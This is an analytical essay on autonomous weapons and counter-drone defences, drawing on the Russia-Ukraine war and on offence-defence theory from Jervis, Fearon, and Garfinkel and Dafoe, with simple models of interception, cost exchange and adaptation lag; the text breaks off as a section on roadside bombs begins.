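# Offence and defence in autonomous weapons: how each side adapts, and what that means for escalation

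## Autonomous weapons, the defences against them, and the questions at issue

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armies have long had simple ones, such as land mines, but most of the current interest is in small drones, and much of the pressure to make those drones autonomous comes from the defences against them. A pilot steers a cheap explosive drone by radio, and a defender can jam the signal so that the pilot loses control. The attacker then builds a drone that doesn't need the radio link. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, engineers and officials and describes two such answers from Ukraine. One is an optical fibre control cable that unreels behind the drone, and the other is onboard guidance that takes over for the last stretch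 of flight. Jammers don't work against a cable, so soldiers try to shoot the drones down instead, and one soldier Molloy interviewed spoke of a huge demand for hunting shotguns.

Each step in that chain is a countermeasure, meaning any change in equipment or tactics that makes an opponent's weapon or defence less effective. The two questions that matter for policy are under what conditions defenders have gained from this cycle, and whether defences that keep adapting calm the competition or speed it up. The answers depend on what counts as autonomous, as a defence and as success, and people use all three terms loosely.

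### Degrees of autonomy

Under remote piloting, a person watches the drone's video and steers it throughout the flight. In pre-programmed flight, the drone follows a stored route to fixed coordinates without a pilot, finding its position from satellite signals or by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Autonomous long-range weapons of the Russian Federation"), a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026 by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces the image-matching method to American cruise missiles of the 1980s. With autonomous terminal guidance, an operator picks a target on the screen and the software steers the final approach, even if the link fails or the target moves. With autonomous target selection, the machine searches an area, classifies what its sensors detect, and attacks an object that no person has picked out.

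A weapon is autonomous only if it selects its own targets, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, also covers semi-autonomous functions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A sophisticated drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it waits for a person to choose its target, and a crude one is autonomous if it doesn't. Academic writers prefer the terms "in the loop", for a human who must approve each attack, and "on the loop", for one who supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised types.

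Human approval can be nominal, though. Molfar and AIN cite work by Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on software that recommends targets for a person to confirm. When the software proposes more targets in less time, the operator has less chance to check each one and may end up approving them unchecked.

No international definition exists. A draft by the UN's expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), came close to the American wording but added that a weapon can still meet the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. These texts are all still changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, as discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A UN conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty,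 according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

In late 2026, remote piloting, pre-programmed flight and terminal guidance are all widely used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, recorded the start of serial production of one Russian drone with terminal guidance in May 2025. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until the summer of 2026 machine vision had worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly operate at once within a few years.

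Some autonomous weapons are already flying. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had selected its target itself. They based this on the drone's lack of an antenna, the radio silence of its group of about six drones, and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise. In their reconstruction, an operator programmed the flight to the petrol station and the software then picked out something there, such as a propane tank. The UN draft would still count this as autonomous, even though a person chose the location. The account depends on forensic work by one side in the war, although New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar wrecks. Meduza calls the system experimental, which may understate how many are in use. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted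 in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported mass use over the city three days before the strike.

One machine can also work at several of these levels. A Ukrainian brigade flies a drone that operates with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026). Some older weapons have met the definition for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun on warships, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, and the Harpy loitering munition, which circles until it detects a target. All of these can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger each time.

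Much of the evidence cited about autonomous weapons therefore concerns piloted drones, drones on fixed routes, or drones that steer themselves only for the last few seconds of flight. How well it applies to autonomous weapons depends on the defence. A gun that hits a piloted drone can also hit an autonomous one of the same size and speed if someone detects it in time, but a jammer's record against piloted drones is little guide to how it would perform against drones with no radio.

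### Five things a defence can attack

The most direct defence is to physically attack the drone with missiles, guns, shotguns or interceptor drones (drones built to destroy other drones in flight). These weapons work whether a person or software is steering the drone, but they need warning, and autonomy can reduce it. Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio traffic, and Zakharchenko reports that the new Russian drones may slip past conventional detection systems.

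Other defences attack the control link, usually by jamming it. Jamming is the best-known part of electronic warfare, the use of the radio spectrum to detect, disrupt or deceive an opponent and to protect against an opponent doing the same. It is useful against weapons piloted by radio, but stops working once the attacker switches to a cable or to terminal guidance.

A drone without a pilot still has to navigate, so a defender can jam the satellite signals it uses or spoof them, which means sending false signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. Attackers can respond by using camera-based navigation, and Molfar and AIN report that Russia already uses it in several drones.

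Decoys, camouflage and altered markings can in turn deceive software that relies on cameras, causing it to miss a real target or strike a worthless one. Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that a few stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car, and that software which recognises a tank on a sunny day may fail in fog, in snow or when a tree hides part of the vehicle. He expects armies to counter such simple tricks by combining several sensors.

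The remaining class covers the people and factories behind the weapon. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how Russian forces use drones to find Ukrainian drone pilots, radars and jamming sites, then strike them with artillery and glide bombs. Training schools matter as much as pilots. Bondar (2026) calls them a central engine of Russian combat power because they turn a new technology into a skill faster than formal institutions can. Defenders can also target supply. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in Russian unmanned systems came from companies headquartered in the United States, but export controls may not stop the supply because most of these components are ordinary commercial electronics. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computer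 in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available there through resale markets.

Counter-autonomy means defeating an autonomous system by destroying it, cutting its links, or misleading its sensors and software. The term excludes strikes on pilots and factories because those prevent the flight. A drone that gains autonomy can still be defeated, but it relies on its camera and software instead of a radio link, so the defender has to switch from jammers to decoys or go back to shooting it down.

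### Defending in a battle and defending in a war

"Defence" has two meanings that often conflict. Tactical defence is protection within an engagement, as when a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile. Strategic defence concerns a state's aims in the war as a whole, where it tries to keep what it has but not to take what belongs to another.

Kallenborn observes that autonomous weapons have so far mostly served tactical defence, and that tactical defence may support a strategic offensive. An invading column needs protection from drones at least as much as the town it is advancing on does. A new system that lets armoured vehicles cross open ground under drone attack would be a defensive success if measured by drones destroyed, but it could also enable a successful invasion. The type of equipment seldom determines whether its use is offensive or defensive. According to the Kyiv Independent,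 both armies use the same small drones extensively for offensive and defensive operations.

Tactical attacks can also serve strategic defence. Ukraine is fighting to hold its own territory, and Molloy reports that in 2025 it flew about 30,000 long-range drone sorties against refineries, ammunition stores and arms plants in Russia. A state at peace that fears a drone attack could reason similarly and hit the launch sites before any drones have flown, which the other state would find hard to tell from aggression. Of the five classes, attacks on people and factories raise this problem most sharply, because the defence itself consists of bombing another country.

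### Three measures of success

The interception rate is the share of launched weapons that the defender reports as destroyed or disabled. The weapons that get through are called leakage. If an attacker launches N weapons and the defender stops a share r, then N × (1 − r) get through. For May 2026, Molloy gives an interception rate of 92 per cent for Russian one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. Kasapoğlu puts that month's attack at more than 8,000 drones and decoys, about twice the volume of May 2025. Together, these figures imply that roughly 640 got through, though they come from different counts. If Russia had launched half as many, the same number would have got through at an interception rate of 84 per cent. Damage can therefore stay constant or even grow while the interception rate rises. Molloy judges that leakage of 5 to 10 per cent of a large salvo is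 enough to do significant cumulative harm to power generation.

The interception rate also omits what was hit by the weapons that got through, and how many of the destroyed ones were decoys. Nor is it a neutral statistic. Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* reports improved Ukrainian rates, but these come from the defending government's own minister. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down a record 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026, but that count comes without a total for comparison, and Ukrainian drones hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May.

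The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to mount it. Kasapoğlu prices a Russian one-way attack drone at $20,000 to $30,000 and Western interceptor missiles at $450,000 to about $3.7 million. At one missile per drone, the defender spends between 15 and 185 times as much as the attacker. Interceptor drones cost between $1,000 and $5,000 by Molloy's figures, and using one per attack drone lowers the ratio to a quarter or less. If only half of the interceptors hit, the defender needs two on average for each kill and the ratio doubles. These figures exclude the cost of radars and crews.

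More importantly, the cost ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Spending $3.7 million on a missile makes sense if it saves a power station, however cheap the drone was. The ratio helps show which side can keep going longer, but only when considered with each side's budget and stocks. Kasapoğlu thinks Russia sends massed drones partly to exhaust Ukraine's limited supply of Western interceptors. Even with enough money, Ukraine may not be able to replace them in time.

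Adaptation lag is the time between the appearance of a new weapon or defence and an effective answer to it. People who work with drones in Ukraine describe it in weeks, but its length depends on whether it is measured to the answer's first prototype or to its mass use. Drones with fibre-optic cables, for example, are an answer to jamming. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, early in the full-scale war, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. A Ukrainian specialist first documented Russian drones of this kind at the front in March 2024, and production of the fibre grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. The answer therefore took years to reach mass use.

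### Why a successful defence may not calm the competition

When a countermeasure cuts the losses from a weapon, the attacker may give up or adapt. He may abandon attacks that are no longer worthwhile, and a state that trusts its defences has less reason to strike first or to match every purchase its neighbour makes. Theorists of the offence-defence balance (the relative ease of attacking and defending, for a given objective and kind of conflict) rely heavily on this hopeful case. But the attacker may also buy more drones, remove the pilot, or attack the defender's crews and radars. In the example described earlier, the attacker wanted a drone without a radio because jamming had worked.

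The figures for May 2026 fit this less comfortable pattern, because a defence that stopped nine drones in ten faced twice as many drones as a year earlier. But they do not prove it, because Russia was expanding its drone factories and might have sent just as many against a weak defence.

Effective defences can also alarm neighbouring states if they could protect an advancing army. This is a security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Kallenborn thinks the unreliability of autonomous weapons may favour defenders, who can shape the ground on which the machines must work. He also thinks these weapons may make wars easier to start, because they put fewer of the attacker's own people at risk.

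"Speeding up" can refer to faster technical change, to states buying more weapons, or to escalation, which is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because engineers on each side can introduce new countermeasures every few weeks in a war whose aims and front lines hardly move, and a drone that comes down in a neutral country can widen a war without any new technology.

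The question about gains is also easier to study. Researchers can compare losses before and after a countermeasure is introduced, although wartime figures are often unreliable. To find out whether a defence sped up the competition, they would have to know what the attacker would have built without it, which they cannot observe.

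## What theories of offence and defence predict

The security dilemma can push even governments that want only to keep what they have into arms races and war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when this happens. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked the article among the most influential international relations articles of the previous 25 years. Writers on autonomous weapons still borrow Jervis's terms.

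Jervis's answer depends on two things. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, by which he means whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. The second is whether the forces a state needs to protect itself look different from those it would need to attack.

"Easier" covers both money and timing, and Jervis separates them. On money, he asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, a state can offset $100 million of new enemy weapons with $50 million of its own, the enemy needs only $25 million to restore its position, and the arms buying soon tapers off. On timing, he asks whether a state with given forces does better by striking first or by waiting to be attacked. If a first strike would cripple the other side, even a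 peaceful government has a reason to attack once it thinks war is coming.

Combining the advantage with the question of appearance gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States can't protect themselves without threatening others, and attack is the best protection. | The security dilemma remains, but states that don't want to expand can usually all be secure enough. |
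| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies and mobile guns can do both. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous case, partly because Bismarck's short, decisive wars had wrongly persuaded leaders that the attacker would win quickly. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender so heavily that Jervis thinks the same countries could have been in the doubly stable case if their leaders had understood their weapons. Mistaken beliefs about weapons can therefore be as dangerous as the technology, which is a reason to worry about autonomous drones, because their combat record is short.

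### Telling an interceptor from an attack drone

Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems qualify. Anything that moves is harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, since they have to wait for an aircraft to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless to classify weapons this way, because the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis accepted that many cases have no clear answer, but he thought that some forces are plainly more useful for holding ground than for taking it.

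Interceptor drones do poorly on this test because they resemble attack drones. A gun fixed to the roof of a power station can't threaten anyone across the border, but an interceptor flies, carries a camera and often an explosive charge, and may use the same kind of terminal guidance as a drone built to hit vehicles. Range is the best clue to its purpose, since an interceptor that can stay up for only a few minutes can't bomb a distant refinery. But many front-line attack drones also have a short range, and an attacking armoured column could bring interceptors with it. A government that counts its neighbour's drone factories and trained pilots can estimate how many drones the neighbour can field, but it learns very little about whether they are meant for attack or defence.

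Jervis expected visible differences between offensive and defensive forces to let peaceful states recognise each other, give them warning of an attack, and let them agree to ban offensive weapons. Much of this benefit is lost when the forces look alike. The length of the warning depends on how long an aggressor takes to acquire the forces for an attack. If a factory can switch from interceptors to attack drones in a few weeks, a neighbour gets only a few weeks' warning, and a treaty banning attack drones would leave in place the production lines that could make them.

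Interceptor drones therefore belong in the top row of the table, where the outcome depends heavily on whether the defence has the advantage. If it does, Jervis thinks a state's overall level of spending is still some evidence of its intentions, and governments can safely react slowly to each other's purchases. If it doesn't, a large interceptor programme could frighten a neighbour almost as much as an attack drone programme.

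### Measuring the advantage

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, say the offence-defence balance is usually measured as a ratio of investments, and they quote two versions. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio favours the defender. Sean Lynn-Jones gives the example of an attacker who must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, which makes the balance 3:1.

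Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio differs from the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of stopping a drone with the price of the drone. An attacker can repeatedly force the defender to spend more than the drones cost and still take no ground. Drones would shift Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio towards offence only if they made it cheaper for an army to seize and hold land. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as when cheap drones exhaust a country's missile stocks and also make it nearly impossible for either side's tanks to advance.

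Fearon accepts the basic idea but doubts that anyone can measure the balance for a whole period by examining its weapons. A weapon can have different effects depending on how armies use it and what else they have. New technologies also arrive together, and no one has a good way to weigh, for example, the railways and better organisation that made nineteenth-century armies more mobile against the rifles that made defenders deadlier. The same invention can also favour offence for one country and defence for another. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid some of these problems by asking only what ratio of forces a particular attacker would need against a particular defender. But as Fearon points out, they can then no longer describe the balance in an entire era, which was meant to explain why some eras had more wars.

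Fearon also objects to confusing the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. The offence-defence balance compares attacking with defending when both sides use the technology well. People often say that tanks gave the offence an advantage in the 1930s, because Germany used them to overrun France. For Fearon, Germany's lead in using tanks changed the balance of power, while the offence-defence balance may hardly have moved. Forty years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large numbers of tanks, and analysts judged that the defence was dominant on the front between them. Much of what looks like an offensive or defensive advantage in the drone war could likewise be one army's head start, which lasts until the other army copies the idea or counters it.

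Lynn-Jones defends offence-defence theory and finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but he still thinks it needs reformulating because scholars have long argued over how to define and measure its central term.

### Whether easy conquest causes war

Jervis expected more wars when conquest is easy, and Van Evera argues the same in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998). He lists ten ways in which a dominant offence makes war more likely and tests them on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. He concludes that the theory does well in these tests.

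Fearon came close to the opposite conclusion for Europe. He infers that the defence was dominant in periods of long wars of attrition with few decisive battles, and that the offence was dominant when wars were short and decisive. By this test, the defence dominated from 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent and on average bloodier, and the offence was stronger from 1815 to 1914, an unusually peaceful century. Some facts support the standard view. Neighbours fight each other far more often than distant states do, and the major powers have kept the peace since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which Fearon counts as favouring defence because they deter attack. But to him, changes in ordinary military technology seem to suggest the opposite.

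Fearon argues that a strong offence makes war a bigger gamble. When the defence dominates, a king can fight over a border province for years, and the worst likely result is that he loses a different one. When armies can win decisively, the same war might end with the enemy in his capital. A ruler who cares more about keeping his throne than about gaining another will prefer to avoid that war, even if he is as likely to win everything as to lose everything. After Napoleon, war put the regime at risk more often, and Fearon thinks that even greedy governments were reluctant to take that risk.

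Fearon analyses war in terms of a bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has a half chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from fighting, whoever wins. Attacking is then worth 40 to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them between 40 and 60. If each would lose only 3 from fighting, the range shrinks to between 47 and 53. Fearon conjectures that a narrower range makes negotiations more likely to fail. Anything that raises the value of attacking narrows the range, while fear of total defeat widens it.

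When both sides have less to lose by fighting, the bargaining range narrows even if the offence-defence balance stays the same. One of Fearon's examples of an invention that would have this effect is an effective missile defence, which would let both sides shield their cities. This is a serious problem for the hope that better defences against drones will reduce tensions. Autonomous weapons also reduce the number of soldiers killed. On the other hand, drones that reach refineries and power stations increase the harm to civilians and the expense to governments. These drones don't threaten to put an enemy army in the capital, so they have little to do with the fear that Fearon thinks restrained nineteenth-century rulers.

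The historical evidence has limits. Fearon needs intervals of around fifty years to collect enough wars, so his method can't detect shifts within a decade, let alone within months. A century of peace may also have had other causes. Governments that see the danger of a new way of fighting may cooperate to contain it, and Fearon notes that offence could then appear to bring a peace that diplomacy produced. Van Evera's earlier work counted such diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance, which Fearon thinks comes perilously close to explaining peace by states' efforts to avoid war.

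A later model suggests that the relation is nonlinear. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worse when the offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be short and to cause relatively small losses. They do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to keep the peace. If that is right, a countermeasure that removes only part of an attacker's advantage could leave both countries worse off. However, the model measures welfare, so a world with more wars can score higher than one with fewer.

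### What happens when both sides buy more

All these arguments treat the offence-defence balance as a fixed feature of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how it changes when attacker and defender both invest more. Cheap drones make this a practical question, because automation lets armies add weapons much faster than they can add soldiers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success can mean the area captured, the number of missiles that hit, or any other measure, and investment can be in money or in weapons. They assess the balance either by fixing the ratio of investments, say at one to one, and asking how well the attack goes, or by fixing the success the attacker wants and asking how much he must invest to get it. In both cases they look at how the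 answer changes as D grows. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio stays the same as D grows, which implies that an attacker who needs $3 million against a defender's $1 million will need exactly $6 million against $2 million.

The main example is a ground invasion in which the attacker may strike at any of N points along a front. At each point he must outnumber the defender by a factor of B to break through, and neither side benefits from placing more than M units of force at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so his best strategy is to spread his force evenly. The attacker's best strategy is to send M units to as many points as he can. If the attacker sends a units to a point that the defender holds with d units, a − B × d of them get through, or none if that number is negative. The total breakthrough is the sum of the units that get through at each point.

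In a simple example, a defender spreads its force evenly across ten points, each defending unit stops two attacking units, and neither side can put more than one unit at a point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 0.6 through at each. The table continues the calculation and also shows how much force an attacker would need to get one full unit through.

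| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through | Share of attackers who break through | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | No force is enough |

As the two equal armies get bigger, the breakthrough grows at first and then shrinks to nothing. When numbers are low, the attacker can always concentrate troops where the defender is thin, and a bigger army lets him push more of them through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". Because space is finite, the defender eventually has enough troops everywhere, which they call "defensive saturation". In this example saturation takes only five units, because half a unit of defenders at a point can stop the most that an attacker can put there.

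The share of attackers who get through falls from the first step, while the number who get through rises. Interception rates can therefore mislead a defender. If he watched only the rate, he would think he was winning when the number getting through had risen from 0.8 to 1.2.

The model's real examples come from the Second World War. France fortified its border with Germany but did not extend the fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans attacked through the gap. In 1944 the Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced Germany to thin out its troops along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe think much larger forces on both sides would have helped the Germans, who could then have defended every plausible landing beach.

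The model leaves out reinforcements and differences between stretches of the front. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing such assumptions doesn't remove the basic pattern, and a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced the same rise and fall. Surprise matters more for drones. If the defender can see where an attack is heading and move forces in time, the gaps close at much lower numbers. Drones that fly without radio contact are harder to detect, so autonomy may help attackers by keeping the defender unaware for longer.

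The same pattern appears in software. Suppose a system contains ten unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't also found it. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Better tools for finding flaws should therefore help attackers first and defenders later. But if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, they help the defender from the start.

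Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from these cases to four conditions. When all four hold, growing investment favours offence first and defence later, though the pattern can also arise without them.

- **Local defence superiority.** Wherever the defender has done all he can, an attack at that spot achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can do all he can everywhere at once.
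- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one spot where he is well ahead of the defender.
- **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every spot, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

### Missiles and swarms

Saturation is the condition most likely to fail, and missile defence shows what happens without it. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula from a textbook on combat modelling by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender shares out D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

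Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose every surviving missile hits, so that Q is 1, and each interceptor works 70 per cent of the time. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, a missile gets through only when both fail, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. An attack with ten missiles would then score 0.9 hits on average, and an attack with 1,000 would score 90, even if the ship had the 2,000 interceptors it needed. The interception rate is 91 per cent in both cases, but the ship would almost certainly be destroyed in the second.

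To keep the expected number of hits below one against 1,000 missiles, the defender would need 6,000 interceptors, six for each missile. The cost-exchange ratio triples only because the attack is larger. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that interceptors fail independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor also fools every other interceptor of the same type, further shots don't help and 30 per cent of the missiles get through.

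An attacker who can afford to grow therefore gains an increasing advantage over a defender who only keeps pace. Saturation would end this advantage, but it would require something like a wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could build one, because so many missiles in the air would get in each other's way or destroy one another, and a ship can store and launch only a limited number.

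Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation more plausible for drones defending against a swarm (a large group of drones that coordinate their movements). Unlike missiles, defensive drones could hover around the target and wait, coordinate closely enough to stay out of each other's way, and each deal with several attackers in turn. They still called the result "plausible but far from certain", and noted that it would matter less if guns turned out to be the main defence. Armed swarms were speculative when they wrote.

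Small interceptor drones are now widely used over Ukraine, but not all of them fit this hopeful description. An interceptor that destroys itself on its target can't attack a second one, and one that has to take off after the alarm isn't already hovering around what it defends. A defence made of such drones is closer to the missile formula, but with a much cheaper interceptor. It can still work well, because a defender may be able to afford five or six cheap drones for each attacker, even though he could never afford that many missiles. This only improves the ratio, though, and if the attacker doubles his salvo, the defender has to buy more drones. A power grid is also much harder to saturate than a ship, because its substations and lines are spread over a whole country.

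### Adding time

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round in which both sides commit everything they have. They guess that extra rounds would leave the basic pattern intact but say they haven't explored this in depth. Their contest success function also stays the same, whereas a countermeasure changes it. For example, an interceptor that hit 70 per cent of the time last month may hit 30 per cent after the attacker alters its drones.

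A simple example shows how much the timing of such changes can matter. It comes from none of the authors discussed here, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an attack with a new weapon succeeds 50 per cent of the time until the defender finds a countermeasure, and 10 per cent of the time after that. Eventually the attacker finds an answer, success returns to 50 per cent, and the cycle starts again. If the defender needs two months to respond and the attacker needs six, each cycle lasts eight months, and the average success rate is

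(2 × 50% + 6 × 10%) / 8 = 20%

If the lags are reversed, so that the defender takes six months and the attacker two, the average is 40 per cent. Both sides' weapons are as good as before, so the attacker does twice as well only because the defender is now the slower side.

Responding faster can help the defender as much as a better countermeasure. In the example where the defender responds in two months, the attacker's average success falls from 20 to about 16 per cent if the defender either responds in one month or uses a countermeasure that lets through 5 per cent instead of 10. An army that spends an extra year perfecting a defence may therefore lose more than it gains.

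But if both sides become twice as fast, the average doesn't change. Lags of one and three months give the same 20 per cent as lags of two and six months. A faster cycle is therefore not evidence that either side is gaining, and a defender can hold a lasting advantage even if the competition never slows down.

The averages hold only if attacks come at a steady rate, which an intelligent attacker would avoid. If he saved his weapons and made half of all his attacks during the two good months, his success rate would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. He would also have a reason to hurry, because a new weapon loses most of its value once the defender can counter it. In wartime, this means large salvos soon after a weapon first appears. In a crisis between states at peace, it could create pressure to start a war while an advantage lasts, and Fearon's head start would then be dangerous because everyone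 knows it is temporary.

### Opposed forecasts for autonomy

In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn argues that whether autonomy favours offence or defence depends on which uses prove important, how reliable the machines are, what they cost, and how they change the cost of war. Swarms could overwhelm air defences and clear the way for manned aircraft, but the same software can improve those defences. Driverless supply convoys would help an invading army if they could cope with ambushes. Better analysis of intelligence would help attackers find weak points and help defenders anticipate attacks. Finding nuclear submarines could outweigh every other use. If networks of underwater sensors and drones could locate them all, a country might lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and with it what many theorists regard as the ultimate defensive weapon. Kallenborn suspects that managing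 such a network and striking everything it found would be harder than it sounds.

Kallenborn thinks unreliable machines may favour the defender, partly because of failures like those of the Uran-9, a Russian unmanned combat vehicle that performed badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. He also expects defensive machines to be cheaper, since they needn't move and can be designed for a known battlefield. This reasoning applies to mines and fixed guns but not to interceptor drones, which must catch a moving aircraft and are cheap for other reasons, such as their small size and short range.

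King (2024) is more sceptical. In *Robot Wars*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, he argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that swarms will favour the offence. According to *AI, Automation, and War*, a review in *India's World* of his 2025 book on the subject, he expects AI to augment human soldiers and commanders more than replace them, partly because of how AI has performed in business.

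His claim about capability has held up the worst. He submitted the article in March 2023, and by the summer of 2026 Russia was sending small groups of drones over Zaporizhzhia that apparently chose their own targets. Half a dozen drones are still far from the swarms he was arguing against, and his other two points don't depend on how capable the software is. A drone that can identify a fuel tank still can't take territory unless infantry, artillery and supplies follow it. The hider-finder theory of air warfare, which treats drones like other aircraft that must hide from air defences to survive, also gives reason to doubt an offensive revolution.

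Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) for a different danger, that autonomous weapons create first-strike instability, in which each side fears it will lose the war if it waits. This is Jervis's question about timing, which Glaser and Kaufmann leave out of their cost ratio and treat separately. If software can find and attack targets faster than people can organise a response, the side that moves second may have little left to respond with, and each government knows that the other can see this. Autonomy could therefore make the first hour of a crisis more dangerous, as Horowitz fears, even if King is right that it doesn't favour the offence over a long war.

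The temptation to strike first depends partly on where weapons are vulnerable. Jervis noted that bombers tempt both sides to strike first if they are easy to destroy on the ground, but not if they are easy to destroy only after take-off. The same applies to defences against drones. Interceptors and guns destroy drones already on their way, so nobody gains by using them early. Strikes on launch sites, pilots and stockpiles work best before the drones have flown, so a defence that relied on them would create a temptation to strike first.

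## Statistics on roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

If adaptation lag matters as much as the arithmetic of attack and countermeasure implies, its effect should be visible in a long war with good records. The American-led wars in Iraq and Afghanistan come closest to that. Soldiers there recorded tens of thousands of attacks with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that insurgents usually placed on or beside a road, while the soldiers' governments spent heavily on ways to defeat the bombs.

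Insurgents set off some IEDs by remote control. Others exploded when a vehicle drove over them, as land mines do, and so crudely resemble autonomous weapons. But the comparison with drones rests mainly on money and pace, since a poor attacker and a rich defender kept changing their equipment in response to each other for a decade. *How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017), by a US Navy bomb disposal officer who served in both countries, attributes more than 3,500 American deaths to IEDs, or 60 per cent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan.

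### Countermeasures and the answers to them

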